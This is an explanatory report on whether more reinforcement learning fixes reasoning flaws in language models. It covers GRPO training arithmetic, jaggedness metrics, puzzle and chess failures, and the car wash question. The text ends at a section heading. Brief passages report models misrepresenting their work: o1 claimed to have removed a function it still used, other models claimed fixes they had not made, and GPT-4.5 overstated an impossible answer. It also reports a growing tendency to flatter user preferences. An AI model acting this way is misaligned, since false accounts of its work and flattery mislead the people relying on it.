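# Reasoning Flaws in Large Language Models: Does More Reinforcement Learning Remove Them, or Must Each Be Fixed Separately?

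## The question, and how reinforcement learning changes a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. The strongest models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but they also get some questions wrong that a child would get right. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model attempts problems and is steered by rewards for right answers. Researchers disagree about whether scaling up this stage will reduce these failures as the model's other abilities improve, or whether each failure will last until somebody trains the model on it.

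Two examples from November 2026 show language models helping with a very hard problem and failing an easy one. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. He said he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's model, as quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a day later *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, certified it as correct. An expert guided that work for months, so it doesn't show what the model can do alone. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a comparison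 relayed in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The easy problem comes from *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test published on 24 November. It shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

In this report, a reasoning flaw is a failure on a task that we would expect a model to solve, given its other abilities. We base that expectation on people, who generally learn to count objects before they learn number theory.

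### From predicting text to earning rewards

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the network and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token a little better. The model after this stage, before any reinforcement learning, is called the base model. It can already solve a fair number of problems, and it solves more if it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) explains that it is unsettled whether a chain of thought is reasoning in the ordinary sense, but the training method that matters most here grades only the final answer.

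The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, an automatic check compares the result with a known answer or runs the submitted code against test cases, and the model receives a reward if the check passes. Nobody shows it a worked solution. A reasoning model is a language model that has gone through a lot of this training and, as a result, writes a long chain of thought before it answers. An RL environment consists of a set of tasks, any tools the model may use on them, and the automatic grader.

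RLVR directly trains a model only on the tasks in its environments. Improvement on any other task is called transfer. A task is out-of-distribution if it differs from the training tasks in some respect, such as length, difficulty or subject. The dispute about reasoning flaws is largely about how much training transfers to out-of-distribution tasks.

### One training step

A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, and published the settings in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The training took 10,400 steps like the following one.

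The step starts with 32 questions. The model answers each of them 16 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the attempts differ. The checker gives every answer a reward, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. (DeepSeek added a reward for putting the working and the answer inside the proper tags, which the arithmetic below leaves out.) The algorithm then compares each answer with the other attempts at the same question and computes its advantage:

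advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The same sum for other groups gives this:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
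|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage become less probable. Two mechanisms keep the change small. One limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. The other, the KL penalty, penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. Over the whole training run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

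In the top and bottom rows of the table, all 16 answers earn the same reward, so the formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. This leaves only the KL penalty to influence the update for that question, which according to *VeriGate* (2026) can make a model unlearn things on hard problems. For the rows in between, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves a ceiling on the strength of the signal. The ceiling is proportional to the spread of the rewards, so it is highest when half the answers are right.

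If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, the chance that 16 attempts all fail is 0.999 to the power 16, or 98.4%, so only about 1.6% of groups contain a correct answer to reinforce. DeepSeek's run passed through its training questions 1.6 times, so a question this hard came up once or twice, and the model most likely learned nothing from it. The developer would need a group of nearly 700 attempts for an even chance of at least one correct answer. Extra compute makes such groups possible, but only for problems in the training set.

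Problems like this are common, and several papers study them. *VeriGate* reports that many training problems were still earning no reward after a full pass of GRPO on the Qwen2.5 models it tested. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems with no correct attempt across the saved versions of a model and found that versions with a higher share tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.86). This correlation should be interpreted with some care, since a weaker model will fail more problems outright whatever the reason for its weakness. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one remedy, which detects unanimous groups and resamples them so that each update has something to learn from. This uses compute more efficiently, but a problem that the model still never solves contributes nothing to training.

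If no environment contains the kind of question that exposes a reasoning flaw, the model never samples a group of answers to such questions, and any change in how it handles them is a side effect of training on something else. If the training set does contain these questions but the model almost never gets them right, reward has almost no correct answers to strengthen, so improvement again has to come from training on other problems. This can happen because all tasks share the same weights. If training on neighbouring problems raises the success rate on our one-in-1,000 question to one in 20, then 56% of groups will contain a right answer and direct learning can begin. The algorithm neither guarantees this increase nor rules it out.

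### Measuring an uneven model

Three scores are common in this field, and they can differ widely when a model has reasoning flaws. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k attempts. Suppose models A and B both score 50% on pass@1. Model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 50%. Model B has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, so its pass@4 is about 94% and its pass^4 is about 6%. On the problems that A never solves, A lacks an ability that B has but uses unreliably.

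Pass@k is also used in a long-running argument about whether RLVR lets a model solve anything that its base model could not have solved in enough attempts. GRPO learns from a question only when the group is mixed, and the chance of a mixed group of 16 is the model's pass@16 on that question minus its pass^16. GRPO therefore seldom learns from rare mistakes or rare successes. A model that gets an easy question wrong once in 1,000 attempts produces a mixed group only 1.6% of the time, though when the mistake does appear, the −3.87 in the table penalizes it strongly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, observes that the range of problems a model can still learn from shrinks as the model improves.

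Jaggedness is unevenness in a model's abilities, such as expert performance on some tasks and failure on easy ones. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives an example from July. Three people averaged 96.1% on 85 simple visual problems, while Claude Fable 5, then strong on reasoning and coding leaderboards, solved 3.5%. Anthropic has since replaced that model. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures jaggedness by converting a model's score on each task to the number of human standard deviations above or below the human mean, cut off at, say, 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of those values across tasks. A model that is equally far above people at everything, or equally far below, has an index of zero.

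Their worked example compares two Google DeepMind models on the 2025 AIME and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 deviations above the human mean in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above, for an index of 0.91, which makes it smoother on this measure. The paper acknowledges that two tasks are very few. The human baselines also differ, since people who sit the AIME are already good at mathematics. Another limitation is that once a model reaches the maximum score in mathematics, any gain on its weak tasks lowers the index, no matter how fast its mathematical ability is improving.

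The larger problem is that a falling index doesn't show why it fell. Gemini's puzzle score could have risen because the model got better at reasoning in general or because its developers trained it on puzzles. Morris and colleagues suspect that RLVR may make models more jagged by encouraging developers to optimize for specific goals, but they present this as a hypothesis to test. They expect jaggedness to last, though they allow that it may be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system could remove its own weak spots by teaching itself.

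### Kinds of failure

"Reasoning flaw" covers many kinds of failure, and some look easier to train away than others. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts the published cases by type of reasoning and type of failure. The reasoning can be informal (everyday and social judgement), formal (logic, mathematics, code) or embodied (dealing with the physical world). Fundamental failures come from the architecture or the training method and appear across many tasks. One example is losing track of recent information when earlier information interferes. Application-specific limitations affect one domain, such as inferring what another person believes. Robustness issues occur when a model seems competent but fails once somebody rewords the question or changes its order.

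The survey's evidence on this dispute is mixed. GPT-3 largely failed the standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Later models, including the early reasoning model o1-mini, pass many of them, but small changes to the tests could make them fail. Song and colleagues also report that cognitive biases reduced in one context often return in another. These results suggest that flaws may not fade by themselves, but the remedies were mostly prompting, curated data and output filters, and the models are now old. Large-scale reinforcement learning could have different effects.

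### Two views and what they predict

The fill-in view holds that reasoning flaws diminish as developers scale up reinforcement learning, including flaws that the training didn't target. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is some evidence for this view. Its developers rewarded it only for correct answers and properly formatted tags, and it learned to write longer chains of thought, recheck its steps and try alternatives. Rechecking is useful on nearly any question, including questions unlike those in the training set.

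The patch view holds that a reasoning flaw persists until developers aim training data or tasks at it or at its close relatives. The training step can be used to support this view too, because every reward comes from a problem that somebody chose to include. DeepSeek reports, for example, that R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. It was also weak at writing and open-domain questions, which the company attributed to the narrow focus of the training. DeepSeek removed the language mixing from its next model by adding a specific reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. This example is imperfect, because mixing languages is a defect of readability more than of reasoning.

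There is a middle possibility, that training repairs whole families of flaws and leaves distant ones alone. The three make different predictions:

| | Fill-in view | Middle possibility | Patch view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained variants of a known flaw | Scores rise along with reinforcement learning compute | Close variants improve and distant ones do not | The model passes the familiar version and fails once the question changes much |
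| Speed of repair | Gradual, over successive models, whether or not anyone publicised the flaw | A cluster of related flaws improves together when developers add a suitable environment | Abrupt after developers target the flaw, and otherwise little movement |
| New flaws | Testers find fewer, and need more contrived questions to find them | Testers find them mainly in areas without environments | Testers keep finding simple ones in each new model |

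Checking these against released models is hard. Developers rarely publish their training tasks, so when a famous trick question stops fooling models, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the models improved generally or the developers fixed that question specifically. Successive models also differ in size and pretraining as well as in reinforcement learning. Developers who spend more on reinforcement learning usually widen the range of tasks at the same time, so both camps can claim the result as support. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that start from the same base model, train it on a known set of problems and then test it on others.

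The middle possibility can be tested only if researchers specify before the training run which tasks count as close and which as distant. Otherwise, "family" could just mean whichever tasks turned out to improve together, and the middle possibility would fit every outcome.

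## The sliding puzzle and other failures listed in 2025

Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in April 2025, is an early and detailed case for the patch view. Sotala collected failures from a sliding puzzle, tic-tac-toe, coaching, programming and fiction, and was certain that a little training would fix any one of them. Sotala worried that the enormous amount of training models had already received hadn't carried over to tasks this simple. Sotala therefore doubted that such models could become an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle unfamiliar problems as people do, without a breakthrough. Readers then retested several of the tasks, and their arguments partly changed Sotala's mind.

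### The puzzle

Six pieces sit on a three-by-three board, leaving three squares empty. A piece can move into an empty square directly beside, above or below it. The solver has to reach a target arrangement in as few moves as possible.

| Piece | Start | Target | Distance in squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | top left | centre | 2 |
| Leaf | top middle | bottom left | 3 |
| Bell | middle left | bottom right | 3 |
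| Snake | centre | top left | 2 |
| Star | middle right | top middle | 2 |
| Flower | bottom middle | top right | 3 |

Each move shifts one piece by one square, so any solution needs at least 15 moves, the sum of the pieces' distances from their targets. The following solution takes exactly 15, and every move brings a piece closer to its target. Bell goes down, Snake left, Flower right, Star up and Flower up, and then Bell goes right twice. Leaf then goes down twice and left, and Sun goes right and down. Finally, Star goes left, Flower up and Snake up.

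The distances also give a quick way to catch some wrong answers. A piece that takes a detour has to undo every extra step, so detours add moves in pairs. Every legal solution therefore has an odd number of moves, and an answer with an even number must be wrong.

Sotala gave the puzzle to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, and all five broke the rules. Claude's chain of thought included several reported double-checks, but its seventh move took Snake left into a square that Flower occupied, and pieces disappeared from its diagrams and later reappeared. When Sotala asked about that move, Claude found one error in it and offered a correction in which Snake still moved illegally. The other four models each moved a piece diagonally and admitted the mistake when Sotala pointed it out. GPT-4.5 described its solution as "carefully reasoned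 and optimized" and gave the minimum as 30 moves, which is impossible because every legal solution has an odd number of moves.

Claude did know how to solve the problem. In another chat, Sotala asked in general terms how to find the shortest route between two arrangements of such a puzzle, and Claude named an algorithm. When Sotala supplied the specific boards, Claude wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move answer. A standard method is breadth-first search, which lists every arrangement reachable in one move, then every new one reachable in two, and so on until it reaches the target. Six pieces on nine squares have only 60,480 arrangements, so a computer can check them all almost instantly.

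### Solving it with code

Readers soon reported that OpenAI's o1 and o3 solved the puzzle by writing a breadth-first search and running it. Another reader tried o4-mini on the day it was released. It answered 15 and, when asked, listed a valid sequence of moves, though the reader suspected that it had also run a search. OpenAI can't have trained these models in response to the post, because they came out before it or within days of it. It could still have trained them on sliding puzzles, which are common, but I think they more likely learned to write a program whenever a problem suits one.

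 If so, a single trained habit repaired a whole family of puzzles, as the middle possibility predicts.

A test from September 2026 fits this explanation. Math Misery?'s *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* (2026) presented a maze with its own rules, in which the solver must cover 90 hexagons with a chain of paths that each add up to 20. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a C program and returned a valid solution. ChatGPT gave up, which the blog attributes to a time limit on a cheaper plan.

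Readers disagreed about whether running a program counts. The one who tested o4-mini wasn't sure, and another replied that anything that gives the right result is a success. The answer depends on which flaw we mean, because the models both chose a poor method and lost track of where the pieces were. Code corrects the first flaw and makes the second irrelevant to this puzzle. That is enough for someone who only wants puzzles solved, and code can go far beyond what people manage by hand. Healey (2026), in *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver*, describes directing Claude agents for 14 days as they wrote a program for Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto goals. The program solves more of the standard levels than any published solver, including 24 that no program had solved before.

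Losing track of where things are still matters in tasks that involve no programming. In a story that Sotala was writing with Claude, a character left an item in her jacket, hung the jacket in a closet, and later touched the item in her pocket, even though she was no longer wearing the jacket. Tests that forbid code suggest that this second flaw lasted longer than the first. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models, including GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 8-puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and one empty square. The models often made invalid moves. They solved no puzzles even when the researchers gave them only valid moves to choose from, so they were also bad at planning.

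Most people would also struggle without a board to look at. One reader attempted Sotala's puzzle in plain text, without drawing or copying anything, and wrote down every thought. The reader tried to move Star into an occupied square, forgot a move and confused the current board with the target. But the reader noticed these mistakes and reached the 15-move solution given above, with 80% confidence that it was right. Claude had missed similar errors when it double-checked its work.

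When a reader gave Sotala's puzzle to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model described breadth-first search correctly but reported a result of 23 moves without running the search. Its answer also gave five as the number of arrangements reachable in one move, but the correct number is six.

### The other failures

The tic-tac-toe example came from a player whom Sotala quotes. The player beat o1 repeatedly in one chat with the same fork, a move that creates two threats at once, while urging it to try something new. In the last game, o1 conceded when it was one move from winning. After GPT-5 came out, a reader found that the version without extended reasoning still lost to the fork. GPT-5-Thinking blocked it, and won when the reader tried a different fork. This comparison supports the fill-in view, since tic-tac-toe seems an unlikely priority for a developer, but a couple of games are weak evidence.

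Chess gave the opposite result. A reader reported that o4-mini blundered into checkmate within six moves and o3 after 16, while the older GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, played 24 fairly good moves before it began hallucinating pieces. These results also come from roughly one game per model. Futurism reported another tic-tac-toe conversation, this one about rotating the board by 90 degrees. GPT-5 correctly answered that the rotation leaves the game unchanged, but added that players might misjudge edge and corner moves on the turned board, even though it looks exactly the same. GPT-5 failed to dismiss a silly premise, but the conversation doesn't show how well it would have played.

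Sotala had also told models to coach a user by asking exactly one question at a time and keeping each reply to one paragraph. Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7, and OpenAI's models up to GPT-4o, kept breaking these rules, while GPT-4.5 obeyed them in one brief trial. A later comment describes a related failure in the newer Claude Opus 4. When checking a coach's messages against a ten-sentence limit, it repeatedly reported that messages with fewer than ten sentences broke the limit.

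In programming, the common complaint was that models claimed to have fixed code when they hadn't. Sotala quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who asked o1 to replace an outdated function. Twice the model said it had removed the function but returned code that still used it, and then it offered a replacement that didn't exist.

In fiction, Claude's mistakes mostly came from following a usual pattern instead of a specific fact. In a world where people live for centuries, it gave a young character "decades" or "centuries" of experience, in one case only about 1,000 tokens after the story had mentioned her age. It wrote a toddler who, by its own later estimate, thought like a four- to seven-year-old, though it easily corrected the passage when asked. It also suggested that two federal agents pose as health inspectors to enter a haunted hospital, though they had the legal authority to walk in.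 A reader objected that real US immigration agents have posed as local police, so perhaps this last example doesn't belong on the list.

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) comes closest to a systematic retest of failures like these. Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. They classed 22 as expired, 17 as weakened, eight as persisting and three as stronger. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired.

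Some of their results bear on Sotala's list. Models still have difficulty with instructions spread over several turns, but less than before. Newer models rarely abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, but they have become more likely to praise whatever the user prefers. That tendency is related to Sotala's complaint that Claude's verdict on a character flipped with the wording of the question. The failures that have disappeared mostly involve tasks with checkable answers, such as counting letters, while those that persist mostly involve preference and judgement. This fits Sotala's expectation that reasoning models would improve mainly where answers are easy to check. But developers also read widely cited findings and may have fixed some of these failures deliberately, and these results can't show how much of the improvement came from such fixes.

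### What a later success would prove

Sotala wrote that later success on these exact tasks would provide "zero evidence" of progress towards AGI, since AI companies might read the post and fix the listed failures. It is consistent to count the original failures as evidence but discount later successes, because publishing the list gave developers a reason to train on it.

"Zero" is too strong, though. Suppose a model that had improved in general would solve the puzzle with 90% probability, and one that hadn't would solve it only if its developer had trained on such puzzles, which has a probability of 30%. A success would then be three times as likely from the first model, so it should triple the odds we give to general improvement. It would be almost no evidence only if we were nearly sure that the developer had trained on the task, which is plausible for a famous trick question but much less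 so for a question about an item left in a jacket.

Sotala's more useful prediction is that models that learn everything on the list will "continue to show puzzling deficiencies in other important tasks" for which nobody has trained them. Testing this requires fresh tasks for each new model.

### Templates, and the replies

Sotala explains the failures with an idea from Thane Ruthenis, another writer on the forum. On this account, a language model retrieves the stored problem that most resembles the one it is given, fills in the details and solves that instead. People can also start from a stored template, but they keep reshaping it until it matches the actual problem. Ruthenis compares the model's method to filling an irregular outline with ready-made paper shapes, whereas a person would colour it in with a pencil. With enough shapes the two results become nearly the same, but the number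 needed may be impractically large.

This explains the fiction well. Most children in stories are older than toddlers, so Claude's toddler came out too old, and a request to rewrite the passage called up a different template. But almost any result would fit, because a success can always be put down to a closer template. Ruthenis did make one testable suggestion, that the method might stop improving at around the level of GPT-4, and it turned out to be wrong. Sotala's expectation that models would produce few novel results was wrong too, as the new theorems of 2026 show. But those theorems come from a field where a computer can check the answer, and Sotala was most doubtful about fields where it can't.

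Some replies appealed to the record of such predictions. A reader who had earlier written *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* had listed the strongest concrete challenges to the generality of language models, and saw performance on them improve dramatically within four months. In that essay, the reader recalled that as late as 2020, some in the field argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Sotala answered that the record also supported the opposite view, since people have predicted that each new model would finally stop applying templates, and each has gone on failing in familiar ways. Both descriptions can be true, and neither side had counted failures to see whether new ones were becoming rarer.

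Another reader compared the failures to optical illusions. In this reader's view, they look baffling because they occur in text and human culture has no experience of them, but a model could learn to work around them if its training supplied feedback. The reader thought long reasoning training was the only plausible source of that feedback, and that there hadn't yet been enough of it. Chains of thought were then 30,000 to 70,000 tokens long, and the reader expected longer chains to keep helping up to about a million. The reader proposed checking whether Sotala's observations still held after late 2025, or perhaps after the first half of 2026. The 8-puzzle results, from November 2025, show that at least one closely related weakness lasted until about then.

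Others replied that people transfer their knowledge poorly too. Seth Herd, who writes about adding memory and other systems to language models, noted that people who have learned a puzzle often seem not to apply what they learned when experimenters change its names and appearance. Students likewise need explicit prompting to use their schooling in a new domain, much as Claude needed the general question before it suggested writing a program. Someone else blamed the schools for this. The comparison with people weakens Sotala's argument that poor transfer points to a barrier to AGI, but it doesn't support the fill-in view, because those who make it agree that models transfer poorly. Herd was optimistic because he thought reinforcement learning was rapidly teaching models when to think carefully.

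Sotala originally put 70% on reasoning models not changing the overall picture, because a longer chain of thought doesn't help if it heads in the wrong direction, and extended thinking had made no clear difference to Claude's fiction. While answering the optical-illusion argument, Sotala wrote "let me consider this from an opposite angle", and then noticed that this was a general habit a model could learn. Another such habit was asking whether anything in a draft is strange or contradicts something established earlier, which might catch most of the failures on the list. Sotala's confidence fell to "something like 30% at most".

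The revision is based on what training could teach, and no new test supports it. The idea is credible because DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to recheck its steps without being asked. But Claude rechecked its work on the sliding puzzle and still missed the illegal moves. Developers can reward effective checking in mathematics, where a wrong answer exposes a careless check. No automatic grader can reliably judge whether a fictional toddler sounds like a toddler, so fiction would improve only if good checking transferred from other subjects.

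A later commenter on the same forum is more pessimistic about that transfer. In this view, pretraining gives models broad but weaker abilities, while RLVR gives them strong but narrow ones. A model can learn new things from the text in its context, but only at the weaker level. The commenter concludes that gaps will have to be "addressed manually by changing the training data", and that bigger models or better tools won't gradually close them. The commenter accepts that this could change within a few years if models learn to run such training on themselves. The patch view would then still be right about how flaws get fixed, but people would no longer have to fix them.

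### A model that fails the easiest puzzle

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which 15 numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four board with one empty square. In each training example, the first 16 tokens described the starting board, the next ones named the tile to move at each step, and a full stop marked the end. A conventional program solved a million random starting boards to supply these examples.

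The trained model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, matching the program's moves exactly on 2,996 of them. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move away from the solution. It made a few moves and tried to slide a blocked tile. Given an already solved board, where it only had to produce the full stop, it again made some moves and failed. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence didn't indicate that they were wrong.

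The failure comes from how the starting boards were chosen. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. The model was almost perfect on the kinds of boards common in its training, but its accuracy collapsed on easier ones, whereas people who learn the puzzle fail on the harder boards first.

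Each of the million solutions passes through a board one move from the end, so the model had encountered such boards a million times, but only after a long run of moves and never as the starting position. This suggests that it had learned how a typical solution continues rather than a rule for choosing a move from any board. Tests on scrambled boards can't distinguish between the two.

Bhatia's model was trained only on this puzzle, by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. A large language model's training data includes the rules of many games, which might make up for such a gap. Still, RLVR on randomly scrambled boards would have the same problem, because a nearly solved starting board would almost never come up. The obvious fix would be to add some easy boards to the training set. Testing the fill-in view would require leaving those boards out, training the model on other puzzles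 instead, and checking whether it learned to finish this one.

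## The car wash question

In February 2026, a question went round social media: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters ..." The car has to be at the car wash, so the answer is to drive. The person who posted the question on 15 February had tried it on ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. This failure is more surprising than failing Sotala's sliding puzzle, because the puzzle takes at least 15 moves and some way of keeping track of the board, while this question takes a single step of reasoning. A success is also harder to interpret, because there are only two possible answers and a model can pick the right one for a bad reason.

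### The test of 53 models

By 19 February, Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one service, had put the question to 53 models, asking each to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first try, 11 chose "drive", the right answer (Wunderlich, 2026, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Opper then asked every model ten more times. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4 were right every time, 15 models were right sometimes, and 33 were never right. Ten tries can't establish that a model is reliable, because one that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of getting ten in a row.

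Most of the wrong answers were based on 50 meters being a short distance and walking saving fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer included the point that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home. Perplexity's Sonar model correctly recommended driving on the first try, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the extra food pollutes more than driving 50 meters. In the ten later tries, it gave the same reason but recommended walking each time.

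For a human comparison, Opper had Rapidata, a company that collects answers through short surveys in mobile apps, put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". GPT-5 chose it seven times out of ten. The question may therefore be harder for people than it seems, though some of their errors are probably careless, since people tapping through a survey have little reason to concentrate. The models that answered "walk" made the error even while writing out reasons for it.

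Opper sells tools that give models extra context, and Wunderlich's article recommends extra context as a remedy. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the article's diagnosis. There is less reason to doubt its counts, since Opper released the full data.

### Removing the constraint

Sonar's first answer was right for an absurd reason. A model might also say "drive" simply because driving is the safer choice in questions like this one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test for this in *The Model Says Walk* by asking each question in two versions. In one, an unstated constraint rules out the tempting option, as when the user wants to wash a car. In the other, changing one fact removes the constraint, as when the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. A model that has understood the situation will say "drive" in the first case and "walk" in the second, while a model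 that leans towards driving will say "drive" in both.

Call the answer that respects the constraint the cautious answer. The score for a model, which Li and colleagues call its selectivity, is

S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is the probability that the model gives the cautious answer when the constraint is active, and p_R is the probability that it gives the same answer when the constraint has gone. A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that always says "walk".

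Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs, called CORE-100, in which the two versions differ by very few words. Changing a couch into a lamp, for instance, removes the problem that the object is too heavy to carry. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer to each version, and they fixed the pairs before showing them to any model. In July 2026 they gave both versions to ten models, seven times each. These are the results for six of the models, with S calculated before rounding:

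| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

An ordinary benchmark would measure only p_A, and Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first with a perfect score. But Claude also gave the cautious answer in 18% of the cases that didn't call for it, so its selectivity, S, is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and it ranks fourth. Claude leads GPT-5.4 by eight points on p_A and 21 on S.

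The ordinary score, which counts only the active versions, overstated the accuracy of all ten models because they all over-applied constraints more often than they missed them. The overstatement equals half the difference between those two rates. For Claude, that is (18% − 0%)/2, or nine percentage points. A model's average accuracy over both versions is (1 + S)/2, which for Claude is 91%, compared with 100% on the active versions alone.

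Only DeepSeek V4 Pro beat the human raters. The comparison favours the humans, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because they used the same ratings to choose the pairs and dropped questions on which people disagreed.

### Why one famous question can't settle it

Suppose a developer notices the car wash question, collects a few hundred others in which the tempting shortcut is wrong, and rewards a model for right answers. The model could earn every reward either by learning to look for the hidden constraint or by always choosing the more laborious option. It would say "drive" to the famous question in both cases, but only in the second would it also tell people to drive 50 meters for a gift card. Accuracy on pairs of questions like these can therefore distinguish a repaired ability from a learned bias towards caution, which accuracy on the famous question alone can't do.

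This account is hypothetical. Li and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so their study doesn't show how any model acquired its bias. The bias could come from pretraining, from training in general carefulness, or from rewards like the ones just described.

They did find one way a developer could create the bias by accident. They had GPT-5.4 grade answers to the pairs and told it what constraint each pair was about. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the gift-card kind of question as wrong, because it enforced a constraint that no longer applied. With neutral instructions, it graded all 480 answers correctly. A developer who used the badly instructed grader to assign rewards would train a model to over-apply constraints.

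If a model scores well on both versions, we know that it can tell them apart, but not whether it learned to do so from general training or from thousands of similar pairs. The fill-in view and the patch view disagree about how the model learned this, so paired scoring alone can't decide between them.

### How much the car counts

Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash, using 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For comparison, they asked about a coffee shop at the same distances. They used seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so they could measure the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly. Their score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the "walk" probability to the "drive" probability, so a positive score means "walk" is more probable.

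In all seven models, the car wash score fell with distance just as the coffee score did, but from a lower starting point, as expected if the need for the car were only one consideration among several. If that need governed the decision, the score would stay below zero at every distance, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The correlation between the car wash and coffee curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and it remained at least 0.80 when the researchers replaced the car wash with a gas station or a tire shop.

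Alibaba's Qwen3-32B is typical. At 10 meters it scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash, and even the lower score means odds of more than 100 to one in favor of walking. The shortest distance at which it preferred driving was five kilometers for coffee and two for the car wash. The car did affect the model's choice, but the model would still have recommended walking to a car wash a kilometer away.

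GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the only one of the seven to favour driving in the original question. It hardly favoured walking even for coffee 10 meters away, with a score of +0.9, so a modest shift was enough to push its car wash score below zero. On average the car moved its score by 2.5, less than the 2.9 for Qwen3-32B, which got the question wrong. The largest shift, 10.1, was in the small Qwen3-4B, but that model preferred walking so strongly to begin with that it still got the question wrong.

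These measurements show only the model's initial preference, because the researchers read the probabilities immediately after the question, before the model could write a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning mainly trains a reasoning model's chain of thought. When Opper asked GPT-OSS-120B for a choice and a reason, it answered "drive" only once in ten tries. The sweep is good evidence that a right answer can come from a weak preference for walking, but CORE-100, which left each model's reasoning at the default setting, is better evidence of how reasoning models behave.

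### Which constraints the models miss

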